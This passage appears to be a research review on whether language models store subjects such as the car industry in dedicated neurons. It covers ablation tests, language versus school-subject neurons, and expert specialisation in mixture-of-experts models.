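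Some neurons will serve both cars and another subject. Culture and language are similarly hard to separate, so *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) separately tested the culture neurons that were not also language neurons. Switching off these "pure" culture neurons did about 76% of the damage of switching off all the culture neurons. For cars, one could likewise switch off the neurons that appear only in the car list, and then those that also appear in the aviation list. Without this step, a large loss on car questions could come entirely from shared neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), for example, leaves shared neurons in each subject's set, so its results show which neurons are needed for a subject but not which are used only for that subject.

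To switch neurons off, one should set them to their average activation over all five subjects rather than to zero. Han and colleagues point out that zero can lie outside a neuron's normal range, so the model may fail because the value is unusual and not because it lacks the neuron's contribution. They replaced activations with those from the other version of the question, but got similar results with zeros and averages.

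The last requirement is a fair random control. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), a study of grammar neurons, compared its 5,228 selected neurons with random ones drawn in equal numbers from each layer. Disabling the selected neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with about 3.6% for the random ones. Matching by layer ensures that the selected neurons don't do more damage only because they are in more sensitive layers. For cars, the random neurons should also be about as active as the selected ones. Most neurons do very little on any given token, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment, removing a dozen at random changed almost nothing, so disabling almost any set of active neurons would do more damage than such a control. The test should also use a hundred random sets instead of one, to show how much the damage varies by chance.

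Suppose the researchers switch off the 500 neurons with the highest car scores, and accuracy on the held-out car questions falls by 30 points. If accuracy falls by only 4 points on aviation and rail and by 2 on law and cooking, the neurons can fairly be called a car region. If it falls by 25 points on aviation and rail, the model uses them for vehicles or manufacturing more broadly. If it falls by 30 points on every subject, the model uses them for answering questions in general. The hardest result to interpret would be a large loss on the questions used in the search and almost none on the held-out ones. The neurons might then belong to individual facts, or the model might have other routes to the held-out answers. To tell these apart, one could repeat the search on the held-out questions and see whether it finds different neurons.

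## Does switching off one subject's neurons damage only that subject?

Switching off one language's neurons damages almost only that language. For school subjects, the most direct test found that the damage spreads to other subjects, although some of its figures suggest otherwise. Researchers who chose the neurons differently found that the damage spread less.

*Decodable But Not Detachable*, from the University of Houston, reports that direct test. It resembles the test proposed above for cars, but uses four broad subjects. The researchers also repeated it with languages and computer code. Without this comparison, a failure to find subject regions could mean that the method never finds regions of any kind.

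### Choosing neurons and measuring damage

The researchers used three open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which have 939,008 neurons between them. For each neuron $i$, they averaged the size of its activation, ignoring the sign, over the texts on subject $d$. If $M_{d,i}$ is this average, the neuron's share of activation for the subject is

$$\sigma_{d,i}=\frac{M_{d,i}}{\sum_{d'}M_{d',i}} .$$

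For example, a neuron might have an average activation of 0.9 on car texts, 0.3 on aviation, 0.2 on law and 0.1 on cooking. The total is 1.5, so its share for cars is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. A neuron with no preference among the four subjects would have a share of 0.25 for each. The researchers counted a share above 0.6 as a strong preference.

The share does not depend on how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with averages of 0.009, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 also has a share of 0.6 for cars, though switching it off would probably change very little.

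For the school subjects, the researchers measured activations on the question alone, without the answer options. In a pilot that included the options, the activations had clustered by the letter the model was about to choose, much as Doimo and colleagues found in later layers.

They then ranked the neurons by their share for each subject and set the top 2% to zero, which came to between about 4,600 and 9,200 neurons, depending on the model. They left out the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because removing those damages everything. As a control, they switched off an equal number of random neurons. The damage that the neurons of $d'$ do to $d$ is

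$$\Delta_{d'\to d} = L_d(\text{neurons of } d' \text{ off}) - L_d(\text{random neurons off}),$$

where $L_d$ is the model's loss on texts in language $d$. For the school subjects, the researchers used lost accuracy instead.

Four subjects give 16 such numbers, which form a damage matrix. Each row is a set of neurons switched off, and each column is a subject tested. The diagonal shows how much each set damages its own subject. If a model had a car region, the car row would have a large number in the car column and numbers near zero in the other columns.

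### Languages separate, school subjects barely do

The school subjects were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other group consisted of English, Python code, Spanish and Chinese. The ranges below cover the three models:

| | School subjects | English, code, Spanish, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.6 | None | 0.65 to 1.14% |
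| Average damage to the target | 0.121 to 0.181 accuracy points | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the others | 0.031 to 0.076 accuracy points | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

The accuracy figures appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, so accuracy on the target subject fell by 12 to 18 percentage points. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 1 nat means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2.7 times lower on average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which makes the correct token more than 5,000 times less likely on average. The loss on English rose by 0.013 nats.

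Most neurons had little preference among the four school subjects. In every model, 99% of neurons had a highest share of no more than 0.388. Yet a linear probe could identify a question's subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy. It can do this by adding up thousands of slight preferences, each too small to make a neuron look specialised.

The absence of school-subject neurons above the 0.6 threshold doesn't by itself rule out subject regions. Most of the neurons in the language masks were also below the threshold, since the four masks hardly overlapped and together covered nearly 8% of a model's neurons, while at most 1.14% of the neurons had passed it. Switching off a language's mask still damaged only that language. The damage matrix is therefore more important evidence than the threshold result.

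The Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the last layers, where the model prepares its output. Many of the Chinese neurons might therefore be needed to write Chinese characters but have little to do with understanding Chinese text. One could test this by switching them off and asking questions in Chinese that the model has to answer in English.

### Mathematics depends on the code neurons

The researchers also gave the models 150 word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with switching off random neurons:

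| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |
| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |

The code neurons matter most in all three models, even though the problems are in English. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code tasks shared many of their most important neurons in larger models.

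With only 150 problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved more problems with random neurons off (36.0%) than with none off (30.7%). The losses from switching off the code neurons are too large and consistent to be chance, but the 10 points that Llama-3.2-3B lost without its Chinese neurons might be chance. The researchers presume, without showing it, that this model saw more Chinese mathematics during training.

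A damage matrix shows damage only to the subjects in its columns. Switching off the code region seemed to damage only code when the other columns were English, Spanish and Chinese. The researchers found the loss in mathematics only because they tested for it separately. This is why the test proposed for cars includes aviation and rail.

### Do regions form where the tokens differ?

The Houston researchers propose that a model develops separate regions only for kinds of text that use different tokens. Chinese and English have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese text keeps adjusting weights that are useful for Chinese tokens and leaves most of those used for English alone. Over billions of tokens, the model comes to use different neurons for the two languages. But biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so training on them adjusts largely the same weights.

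This account predicts that a model has no region for cars. A car review, a court judgment and a recipe in English consist mostly of the same tokens, and words such as "gearbox" are too rare to change that. The texts about cars most likely to rely on separate neurons would be those that don't look like prose, such as lists of part numbers or fault codes. A German car magazine would also depend heavily on a separate set of neurons, but they would be specific to German rather than to cars.

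The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tokens, because the researchers also tested the languages and the school subjects differently. They measured loss on 512-token passages for the languages and accuracy on exam questions for the school subjects.

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained small models on ordinary English from one source, using several copies of the same vocabulary. The copies differed only in their token numbers, so "gearbox", for instance, had a different number in each. A model could in principle learn that the copies mean the same thing, but a model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight copies as with one. Final losses also rose with the number of copies, at sizes from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters.

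The models could have shared what they learned across the copies of a word, because the disadvantage disappeared when Howe and Wingate started all the copies with the same vector. So training on different tokens can keep knowledge apart even when the content is identical and sharing would be better. They measured losses and the similarity of activations, so their results don't show whether the copies used separate neurons. The experiment also can't show that subjects with the same tokens must share neurons, which is the part of the account that matters for cars.

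The results for Chinese and Japanese also fit the account. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the neurons specific to Chinese alone to their average values for the other languages raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01 nats. Doing the same to 232 neurons specific to both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two languages share many written characters. The Houston test didn't include Japanese, so it couldn't have revealed this overlap.

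### How firm is the negative result for subjects?

Damage in the school-subject matrix is spread less evenly across subjects than the Houston researchers describe. In every model, switching off a subject's neurons damaged that subject more than it damaged the others on average. The researchers put the ratio between the two at no more than 2.4 in any model, but their own ranges contradict this. The model with the least damage to other subjects (0.031) must have had damage of at least 0.121 to the target subject, a ratio of at least 3.9. They also report that masks of every size from 0.5% to 20% did no more damage to subjects than random masks did. This is hard to reconcile with the 2% masks, which caused a loss 12 to 18 points larger than the random mask did.

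Elementary science makes the gap harder to interpret. Switching off its neurons damaged all four subjects, which the researchers attribute to the everyday language and common sense in its questions. Switching off the neurons for any of the other three subjects, they say, damaged that subject about as much as the rest. If so, the whole gap between the two averages must come from the elementary-science neurons. The gap is at least 0.045 in every model, and each average covers four subjects, so switching off those neurons would have to damage elementary science by at least 18 percentage points more than the other subjects. That damage would be fairly selective, but it might have nothing to do with science. All the elementary questions came from two other datasets, while the rest came from MMLU, so the neurons could be responding to the style of the questions.

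The random control was also a single draw. The test of seven languages used a stricter control, with three separate draws of random neurons from the same layers as the selected neurons, changed by the same number of standard deviations. They raised the loss on the target language by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. A similar control for school subjects would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

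Sorting questions into broad categories can also make narrow regions hard to detect. A neuron might have an average activation of 1.0 on law and 0.1 on everything else. If law makes up a fifth of the humanities questions, the neuron's average for the humanities is 0.28, and its share is 0.28/0.58, or 0.48. That is below the 0.6 threshold, even though the neuron is ten times as active on law as on anything else. A car region of 500 neurons would be about 0.1% of Mistral-7B, so it could easily fit within the 1% of neurons whose shares exceed the 99th percentile.

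Ignoring the sign of activations hides another kind of selectivity. A neuron with an activation of 1 on car texts and −1 on everything else has a share of 0.25, as if it made no distinction, although its effect on the residual stream is reversed. The test of seven languages avoided this problem by comparing the full range of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages. If $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$, the overlap between two languages is

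$$S_{k,k'}=\int \min\big(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv .$$

The overlap is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if its values never coincide. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the English neurons picked by older methods, which count how often a neuron is positive, did no measurable damage. Removing the neurons chosen by overlap raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats. The same calculation would work for cars and law, and it might find neurons that the share misses.

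### Preferring a subject is not the same as being needed for it

A neuron may be active mainly on car texts without contributing much to the model's answers. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) demonstrates this problem with languages. It compares LAPE, an established method that selects neurons that fire mostly in one language, with a method based on each neuron's contribution to the output. The second method passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. It then selects neurons whose contributions are concentrated in a few texts among those in the target language, but not among those in other languages.

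In Llama-2-7B, switching off the Vietnamese neurons found by LAPE left accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test practically unchanged (0.383, against 0.372 for the intact model). Switching off those found by CRANE reduced it to 0.223, slightly below what guessing would give. But the CRANE neurons were far from exclusive to Vietnamese, since switching them off also reduced accuracy on an English test from 0.458 to 0.352 and on a Chinese one from 0.347 to 0.282. CRANE failed for Chinese, where switching off random neurons did slightly more damage than switching off the ones it selected.

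Activation can still be a useful guide, since the Houston researchers selected neurons by activation alone and found language neurons with very large effects. The choice of test may explain part of the difference. Removing neurons that produce Chinese characters would ruin next-token prediction in Chinese, but the model could still pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. If so, the contrast between languages and school subjects is also less sharp than it looks, because only the languages were tested on loss.

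It can't be the full explanation, though. In the test of seven languages, switching off the neurons chosen by overlap also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice reading questions by 4.9 points in the target language and left it unchanged in the others. The drop was modest, at about 22% of the model's lead over guessing. A fair comparison would also test school subjects on loss, for example by measuring whether removing car neurons makes a model worse at predicting the text of car magazines.

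### Tests that choose neurons by their effect

Studies that select neurons by their influence on the answer tend to find more separation between subjects. Chen and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of localised subject regions. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) reports that removing weights specific to mathematics eliminated performance on a mathematics test while largely preserving general knowledge and reading comprehension. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports that removing the top neurons for mathematics or code from mixture-of-experts models nearly eliminates their ability in that subject.

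Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested subjects most directly. They gave seven models three tests on law, from China, the United States and Switzerland, and one each on mathematics, medicine, everyday physics and translation. They scored each unit by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the right answer was to that activation, a one-step approximation of integrated gradients. They then suppressed the top 0.5% of units for each test and measured the damage on separate questions. Unlike the Houston researchers, they included units in the attention layers.

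In some models, suppressing the units for one test ruined performance on nearly all the others. Onami and colleagues therefore excluded the units that ranked highly for all seven tests, which in Llama-3.1-8B were 2,055 out of 5,570. In every model, suppressing the remaining units then mainly damaged performance on the test they were selected for.

This is weaker evidence for subject regions than it seems, because the models probably lost more than their knowledge of a subject. Before the shared units were taken out, accuracy usually fell to almost zero. On the physics test, Llama-3.1-8B went from 83% to 0%. Each question has only two options, so a model that had lost only its knowledge of physics would still guess about half of them correctly. This one had probably stopped giving usable answers. The tests also differ in language and format, so the units may be specific to ways of answering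 as much as to subjects. Some scores are odd even without selective suppression. GPT-OSS-20B got 5% on the medical test when intact and 23% with random units suppressed.

In three of the models, suppressing the units for one legal test had a weak tendency to damage performance on the other two. The tests cover different legal systems and partly different languages, so the damage is harder to explain by shared wording. If cars followed a similar pattern, removing units found with questions about German manufacturers should also damage answers about Japanese gearboxes.

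A model may use different neurons for different subjects without storing the subjects separately. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons that predict false answers vary from one field of knowledge to another. Separate storage is one explanation the paper considers. Another is that different fields require different kinds of reasoning, such as arguing from precedent in law.

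Han and colleagues' results support a division by kinds of reasoning and suggest that the 2% mask in the Houston test was too wide. In Qwen2.5-32B, switching off the top 0.05% of neurons for a task reduced accuracy on other tasks of the same kind 12.9 times as much as on tasks of other kinds. The ratio fell to 4.7 with the top 1% and 2.6 with the top 5%. The most selective neurons are at the top of the ranking, and a wide mask adds many that are used in several kinds of task. A ratio between 2.4 and 3.9 for the school subjects with a 2% mask is therefore compatible with a small core of selective neurons.

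Han and colleagues also found that language was separate from reasoning in GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, but the kinds of reasoning weren't separate from each other. Their six main models had 24 to 123 billion parameters, while the largest in the Houston test had 7 billion. Subject regions might likewise appear only in more capable models, but no comparable test has looked for them in models as large as Han's. A question about why a car skids on ice might mainly involve neurons for physical reasoning, while a question about its price might mainly involve neurons for arithmetic.

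### Are abilities easier to locate than facts?

In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can locate an ability in a model but not an individual fact. They worded each of 1,000 facts in five ways and applied three existing methods for finding where a model stores a fact. The locations for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 7 to 37%, depending on the method.

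They then averaged each neuron's attribution scores over hundreds of texts of one kind, such as mathematics problems or film reviews, and kept the neurons with extreme averages. These made up 0.08 to 0.28% of all neurons. When they split a dataset in half and repeated the search on each half, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 84 to 98%.

This high overlap is less impressive than it sounds. An average over hundreds of texts is much steadier than a score from one sentence, whether or not the neurons are specialised. Neurons that help with every kind of text would come up in both halves as well. A better test is whether different abilities produce different neurons, and here the results are mixed:

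| Datasets compared | Overlap of neurons |
|---|---|
| Two sets of mathematics problems | 92% |
| Two sets of texts labelled by sentiment | 43% |
| Mathematics and sentiment | 40 to 42% |
| Code and any of the others | 13 to 15% |

Code again shares few neurons with the other subjects. The two mathematics sets share nearly all their neurons, but the two sentiment sets share hardly more with each other than with the mathematics sets. Switching off the mathematics neurons reduced accuracy on the sentiment tests by 16 and 37 points, slightly more than switching off the neurons for one of the sentiment sets did (14 and 36). The loss of mathematical ability couldn't be measured because the intact Llama-2-7B scored zero on GSM8K.

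Huang and colleagues also trained only the selected neurons, which improved average results more than training random ones. After one pass through the training data, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from zero to 24.5%, but training neurons selected for sentiment raised it almost as much. The model may have learned only to choose an option. Huang and colleagues list multiple choice among the skills their version of GSM8K requires, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

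Knowledge of the car industry falls between a single fact and an ability. By the same statistical reasoning, a list of neurons based on a thousand car questions should be much more stable than one based on "Who makes the Golf?". Even a stable list would have to differ from one for aviation to show that the neurons are specific to cars.

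## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models divide the work by subject?

The experts in mixture-of-experts models mostly don't divide the work by subject. Three studies from 2026 looked inside these models, and none found one expert for mathematics and another for medicine. Routers do send text on some subjects to certain experts more often, though, and the studies' findings differ on what an expert specialises in.

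### How a router picks experts

OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight experts per layer for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses four of the 32 experts in each layer.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard procedure. The router is a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by this matrix, which gives each expert a score $h_i$, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

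$$h(x) = W_r x, \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{h_j(x)}} .$$

Only the experts with the highest weights process the token. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i\in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two. If their scores for the token "gearbox" are 2, 1, 0 and −1, their weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's. (Some models first rescale the two weights so that they add up to 1.)

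With this design, an automotive expert seems quite plausible. A linear probe can often identify a text's subject from the activations, and the router is also a linear calculation. Training could give one expert a row in $W_r$ that points in the direction representing cars. The router would then send that expert mostly car text, so it would learn mostly about cars and stay idle during a question about kidneys.

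Load balancing makes it less likely that an expert will specialize in a subject as narrow as cars. Without balancing, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. If the balance is perfect, each OLMoE expert receives one token in eight. Far less than an eighth of what people write is about cars. The vehicle feature in GPT-2 small fired on 0.107% of tokens, less than a hundredth of an expert's share. An expert that handled every passage about cars would still have to use most of its capacity for other text.

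Early evidence also suggested that experts don't specialise by subject. The developers of Mixtral, a 2024 mixture-of-experts model, looked for experts that preferred particular topics but did "not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" by topic (quoted by Lasy and colleagues). *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) lists the Mixtral report among the studies that tie routing mainly to tokens and syntax, and the OLMoE report among those that found experts for broad subjects. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer and uses two per token, so each expert handles about a quarter of all text, and a narrow speciality would be harder to find there than in OLMoE.

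### An expert for brand names

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in small tasks, some of which belong to a subject. They searched two million tokens of text for the passages where each expert had the largest effect on the residual stream. They measured this effect as $g_i(x)\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, the length of the expert's output times its routing weight. For each expert, they showed a language model 20 of these passages, with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and asked for a one-sentence label. The model then used the label to judge whether the expert was active in 20 further passages, half of which belonged to other experts.

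They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes terms from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

Several OLMoE experts have labels closely related to cars. One in layer 13 is labeled "Identifying vehicle and hardware brands to predict specific model names". The label of one in layer 4 covers the model names of vehicles and consumer electronics, and the label of one in the last layer covers mechanical components, vehicles and engineering systems.

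The expert in layer 13 illustrates the difference between a task and a subject. Predicting "Golf" after "Volkswagen" is the same task as predicting a model number after the name of a graphics card company, so the same expert can handle both. It might help a model complete the name of a car, but there is no reason to expect it to hold any knowledge of gearboxes.

To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts, 20 for each, and measured how much each expert raised the score of a word that its label predicted. The expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer, but only eight experts run for each token, so any chosen expert that raises the word's score at all is automatically in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left these experts out 80% of the time. An expert that handles one token in eight would be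 absent 87.5% of the time by chance, so this figure doesn't show selectivity either. The router did consistently choose the experts for their own sentences, which is the useful result.

Herbst and colleagues also tried to measure directly whether experts cover subjects or tasks. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones. They then compared the mix of clusters that an expert promotes, $P_i$, with the average mix in its layer, $Q$:

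$$S_i = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P_i+Q).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. $S_i$ is 0 if the expert's distribution matches the layer's average and 1 if the two don't overlap. For the bracket-closing expert, $S_i$ rose from 0.05 with 10 clusters to 0.35 with 5,000, and late layers as a whole showed the same pattern. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these experts do narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

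I would expect nearly any expert to show this pattern, because merging clusters hides differences between them.

The broad clusters also aren't subjects. The published examples at 10, 50 and 100 clusters are word stems, three-digit numbers and fragments in capital letters. Economics and computing appear only at 1,000 clusters. An expert that handled the entire car industry could therefore also score low with 10 clusters.

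### Herbs, spices and C++

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert serves a set of unrelated small topics, an arrangement they call superposed specialisation. Text contains far more small topics than a layer has experts, so topics have to share experts. If similar topics shared an expert, that expert would specialise in a subject. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why dissimilar topics should share an expert instead.

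One reason a model might not divide its experts by subject is interference. If a single expert handled gearboxes, clutches and engines, a paragraph about a car could activate all of its functions at once, and they might disturb one another. Gearboxes and sonnets rarely appear together, so one expert can hold separate mechanisms for each with little interference.

The other reason is load balancing, though it applies only if training batches contain few subjects. If a batch consisted mostly of car reviews, a car expert would be overloaded while the others went largely unused, and the load-balancing penalty would push the router to spread the car tokens over many experts. OLMoE's batches held four million tokens, enough for thousands of articles, so the penalty would have this effect only if it applied to much smaller portions of a batch.

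To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used SAE features as stand-ins for small topics. They estimated how much each feature helps an expert reach the score it needs for selection, and kept the 20 features that best predicted each expert. A language model described the features, and a clustering method sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert served one coherent subject, all 20 features should fall into one group. If the features were a random draw from 50 equal groups, they would occupy

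$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

groups on average. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

These averages are closer to chance than to a single group, but a single group is a very strict standard. Only 50 groups cover everything people write about, and an expert that specialized in cars might have features for engines, brand names, road accidents and company profits, which would probably fall into several groups. Lasy and colleagues accept that experts keep some thematic coherence. They counted the groups in only one layer per model, the last of OLMoE's 16 and layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b's 24.

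The two studies also disagree about how well a single label describes an expert. When Lasy and colleagues tested Herbst and colleagues' labelling method, its average F1 was only 0.31 on OLMoE and 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b. Descriptions that listed several topics reached 0.60 and 0.49. Part of the gap between 0.31 and Herbst and colleagues' 0.8 comes from the share of positive passages in each test. Half the passages in Herbst and colleagues' test were positive, so a judge who always answered "active" would score 0.67. In Lasy and colleagues' stricter test, 15 of 100 passages were positive, and the same judge would score 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also took their positive passages from the moments when an expert had its strongest effect.

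Both descriptions can therefore be right. An expert may complete brand names when it responds most strongly, but it would have to do various other things the rest of the time, because brand names are far too rare to make up an eighth of all tokens. Even the role-playing expert receives mostly common words such as "and" and "of".

A subject might also correspond to a combination of experts. OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts at a time, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. Lasy and colleagues suggest that these combinations may be easier to interpret than single experts, but they haven't tested this.

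### Neurons for a subject, spread over many experts

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, a study from November 2026 by researchers in Singapore and at the Chinese company Tencent, looks at single neurons in all the experts of a layer. The importance of neuron $i$ in expert $e$ for a collection of texts $D$ is

$$I_i^e(D) = \Big(\sum_{t\in D}\big[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\lVert w_i^e\rVert ,$$

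where $p^e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight for token $t$ (zero if the router doesn't choose it), $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $\lVert w_i^e\rVert$ is the length of its output vector. In an invented case, the router chooses an expert for two tokens with weights 0.5 and 0.25, and one of its neurons has activations of 6 and −16. The products are 3 and −4, and the square root of 9 + 16 is 5. If the neuron's output vector has length 2, its importance is 10.

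The researchers used nine groups of texts. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free-form texts and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only free-form texts. They used 64 documents from each group to select the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer, then repeated the selection with 64 other documents from the same group. In six models, the two sets of neurons for the same group overlapped by 58 to 74%. Sets for different groups overlapped by 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets.

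A group's neurons were concentrated in a minority of experts. The tenth of experts with the most selected neurons held 42 to 74% of them. To find out whether different groups favoured different experts, the researchers took the neurons selected for only one group and calculated

$$F = \frac{\text{the group's share of these neurons in one expert}}{\text{the group's share of these neurons in the whole layer}} .$$

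If mathematics accounts for 10% of the neurons exclusive to a single group in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, $F$ is 3 for that expert. For each group, 13 to 23% of experts had clearly more than their share of the group's exclusive neurons, and together they held 66 to 83% of them. The router also chose these experts more often for their own group's texts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they received 40% of the routing choices for those texts and 14% for other texts. In an older model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference was less than four percentage points.

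This explains how an expert can respond to several subjects while routing still depends on the subject. An expert may hold neurons for chat, medicine and mathematics, but more for mathematics than its neighbours do. Listing everything it responds to will then show a mix of subjects, even though counting where mathematical tokens go will show that it receives more of them than its neighbours.

Some of the link between neurons and routing is built into the score, because a neuron gains importance only when the router selects its expert. The researchers therefore adjusted each score for the number of tokens the expert received. This lowered the typical correlation between $F$ and the router's preference from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, depending on the model. The neuron sets still overlapped much more within groups (49 to 64%) than between groups (16 to 27%).

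The set of most important neurons also changes a great deal during training. Neuron importance rankings from the first and last saved copies of OLMoE's main training run had a correlation of only 0.34. Later fine-tuning changed the rankings much less. A list of car neurons made early in training would therefore soon be out of date, but one made for the finished base model should largely hold for its chat version.

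### Subject or style of question?

The overlap of 58 to 74% is between documents from the same datasets, so it reflects their style as well as their subject. The overlap was lower when the samples differed in format. Averaged over four selection sizes, two samples of multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 67% of their neurons, and two samples of free-form texts shared 61%, but a multiple-choice sample and a free-form sample shared only 35%. Some of this drop may be due to the dataset, which changed along with the format.

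The groups also differed when the format stayed the same, so format doesn't explain all of the difference. At the 6.25% selection, multiple-choice sets overlapped by 59 to 75% within a group and 17 to 25% between groups. In five of the six models, the two medical sets overlapped by 41 to 52%, more than any other pair from different groups. If cars were like medicine, about half the neurons selected using exam questions about cars would also be selected using repair manuals.

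The researchers also switched off the top 10% of neurons for each group and tested the models on matching tasks:

| Neurons switched off | Test | Intact models | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | HumanEval (programming) | 37 to 98% | 0% |
| Mathematics, free-form | GSM8K (word problems) | 20 to 97% | 0 to 1% |
| Chinese, multiple-choice | C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 37 to 84% | 24 to 40% |
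| Medicine, multiple-choice | PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 15 to 76% | 38 to 52% |

Switching off a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points, so the selected neurons clearly matter. But the researchers tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had removed. Between 60 and 72% of the neurons in a typical set at the 6.25% level also belonged to another group's set, and the ablation did not exclude these shared neurons. A model that scored zero on word problems might have lost its ability to do mathematics, or its ability to write a coherent answer to anything.

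The medical results are especially hard to interpret. The intact GLM-4.7-Flash scored below the 55% it would have got by answering "yes" to every PubMedQA question. Qwen1.5-MoE's score rose from 15% to 46% without its medical neurons. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, and the ablation merely changed which answers it gave most often.

The same importance score can show which neurons a model could do without. The researchers' pruning method, RAMPr, adds up each neuron's scores over eleven groups, with law and finance added, and removes the neurons with the lowest totals. A second version puts the groups' scores on a common scale, then uses each neuron's highest score. With a quarter of the experts' neurons removed, the models kept 90 to 98% of their original performance on average. With half removed, they kept 44 to 88%.

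The abilities a pruned model keeps depend on the texts used to choose the neurons. After the first version removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's expert neurons, the model solved only 0.6% of the HumanEval programming problems. When the researchers chose the neurons using only the five free-form groups, it solved 63%. Half the neurons were therefore enough for programming, but not when they were also chosen for multiple-choice questions and the added subjects.

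Removing single neurons doesn't always work better than removing whole experts, as it should if the borders between experts didn't matter. With a quarter removed from GLM-4.7-Flash, the second version of RAMPr averaged 71.9 on eleven tests, against 69.0 for REAP, a method that removes whole experts. But with half removed from Qwen3-30B-A3B, REAP scored 60.8, against 52.7 for the better version of RAMPr.

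### Why did ordinary models show so little?

The Houston test of dense models found no neurons with a strong preference for a school subject, so the distinct sets in mixture-of-experts models need explaining.

The use of a cut-off could partly explain why the sets of neurons for different subjects overlap so little. Suppose a neuron has an importance of 1.1 for cars and 1.0 for law, and the cut-off for both sets is 1.05. The neuron belongs only to the car set, though it is almost as important for law. Many such neurons would produce sets with little overlap even if no neuron were close to exclusive to one subject.

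The measure can't easily explain the whole difference, however. In the six mixture-of-experts models, 10 to 24% of neurons were at least twice as important for one group as for any other. Among the four Houston subjects, a neuron with a twofold lead would have a share of at least 0.4, because the other three subjects would each score at most half as much as the leading one. In the Houston models, 99% of neurons had a highest share of 0.388 or less, so at most 1% could have had such a lead. The comparison is rough because the importance score adds up over tokens, which gives groups with longer texts higher scores and could create some of the twofold leads.

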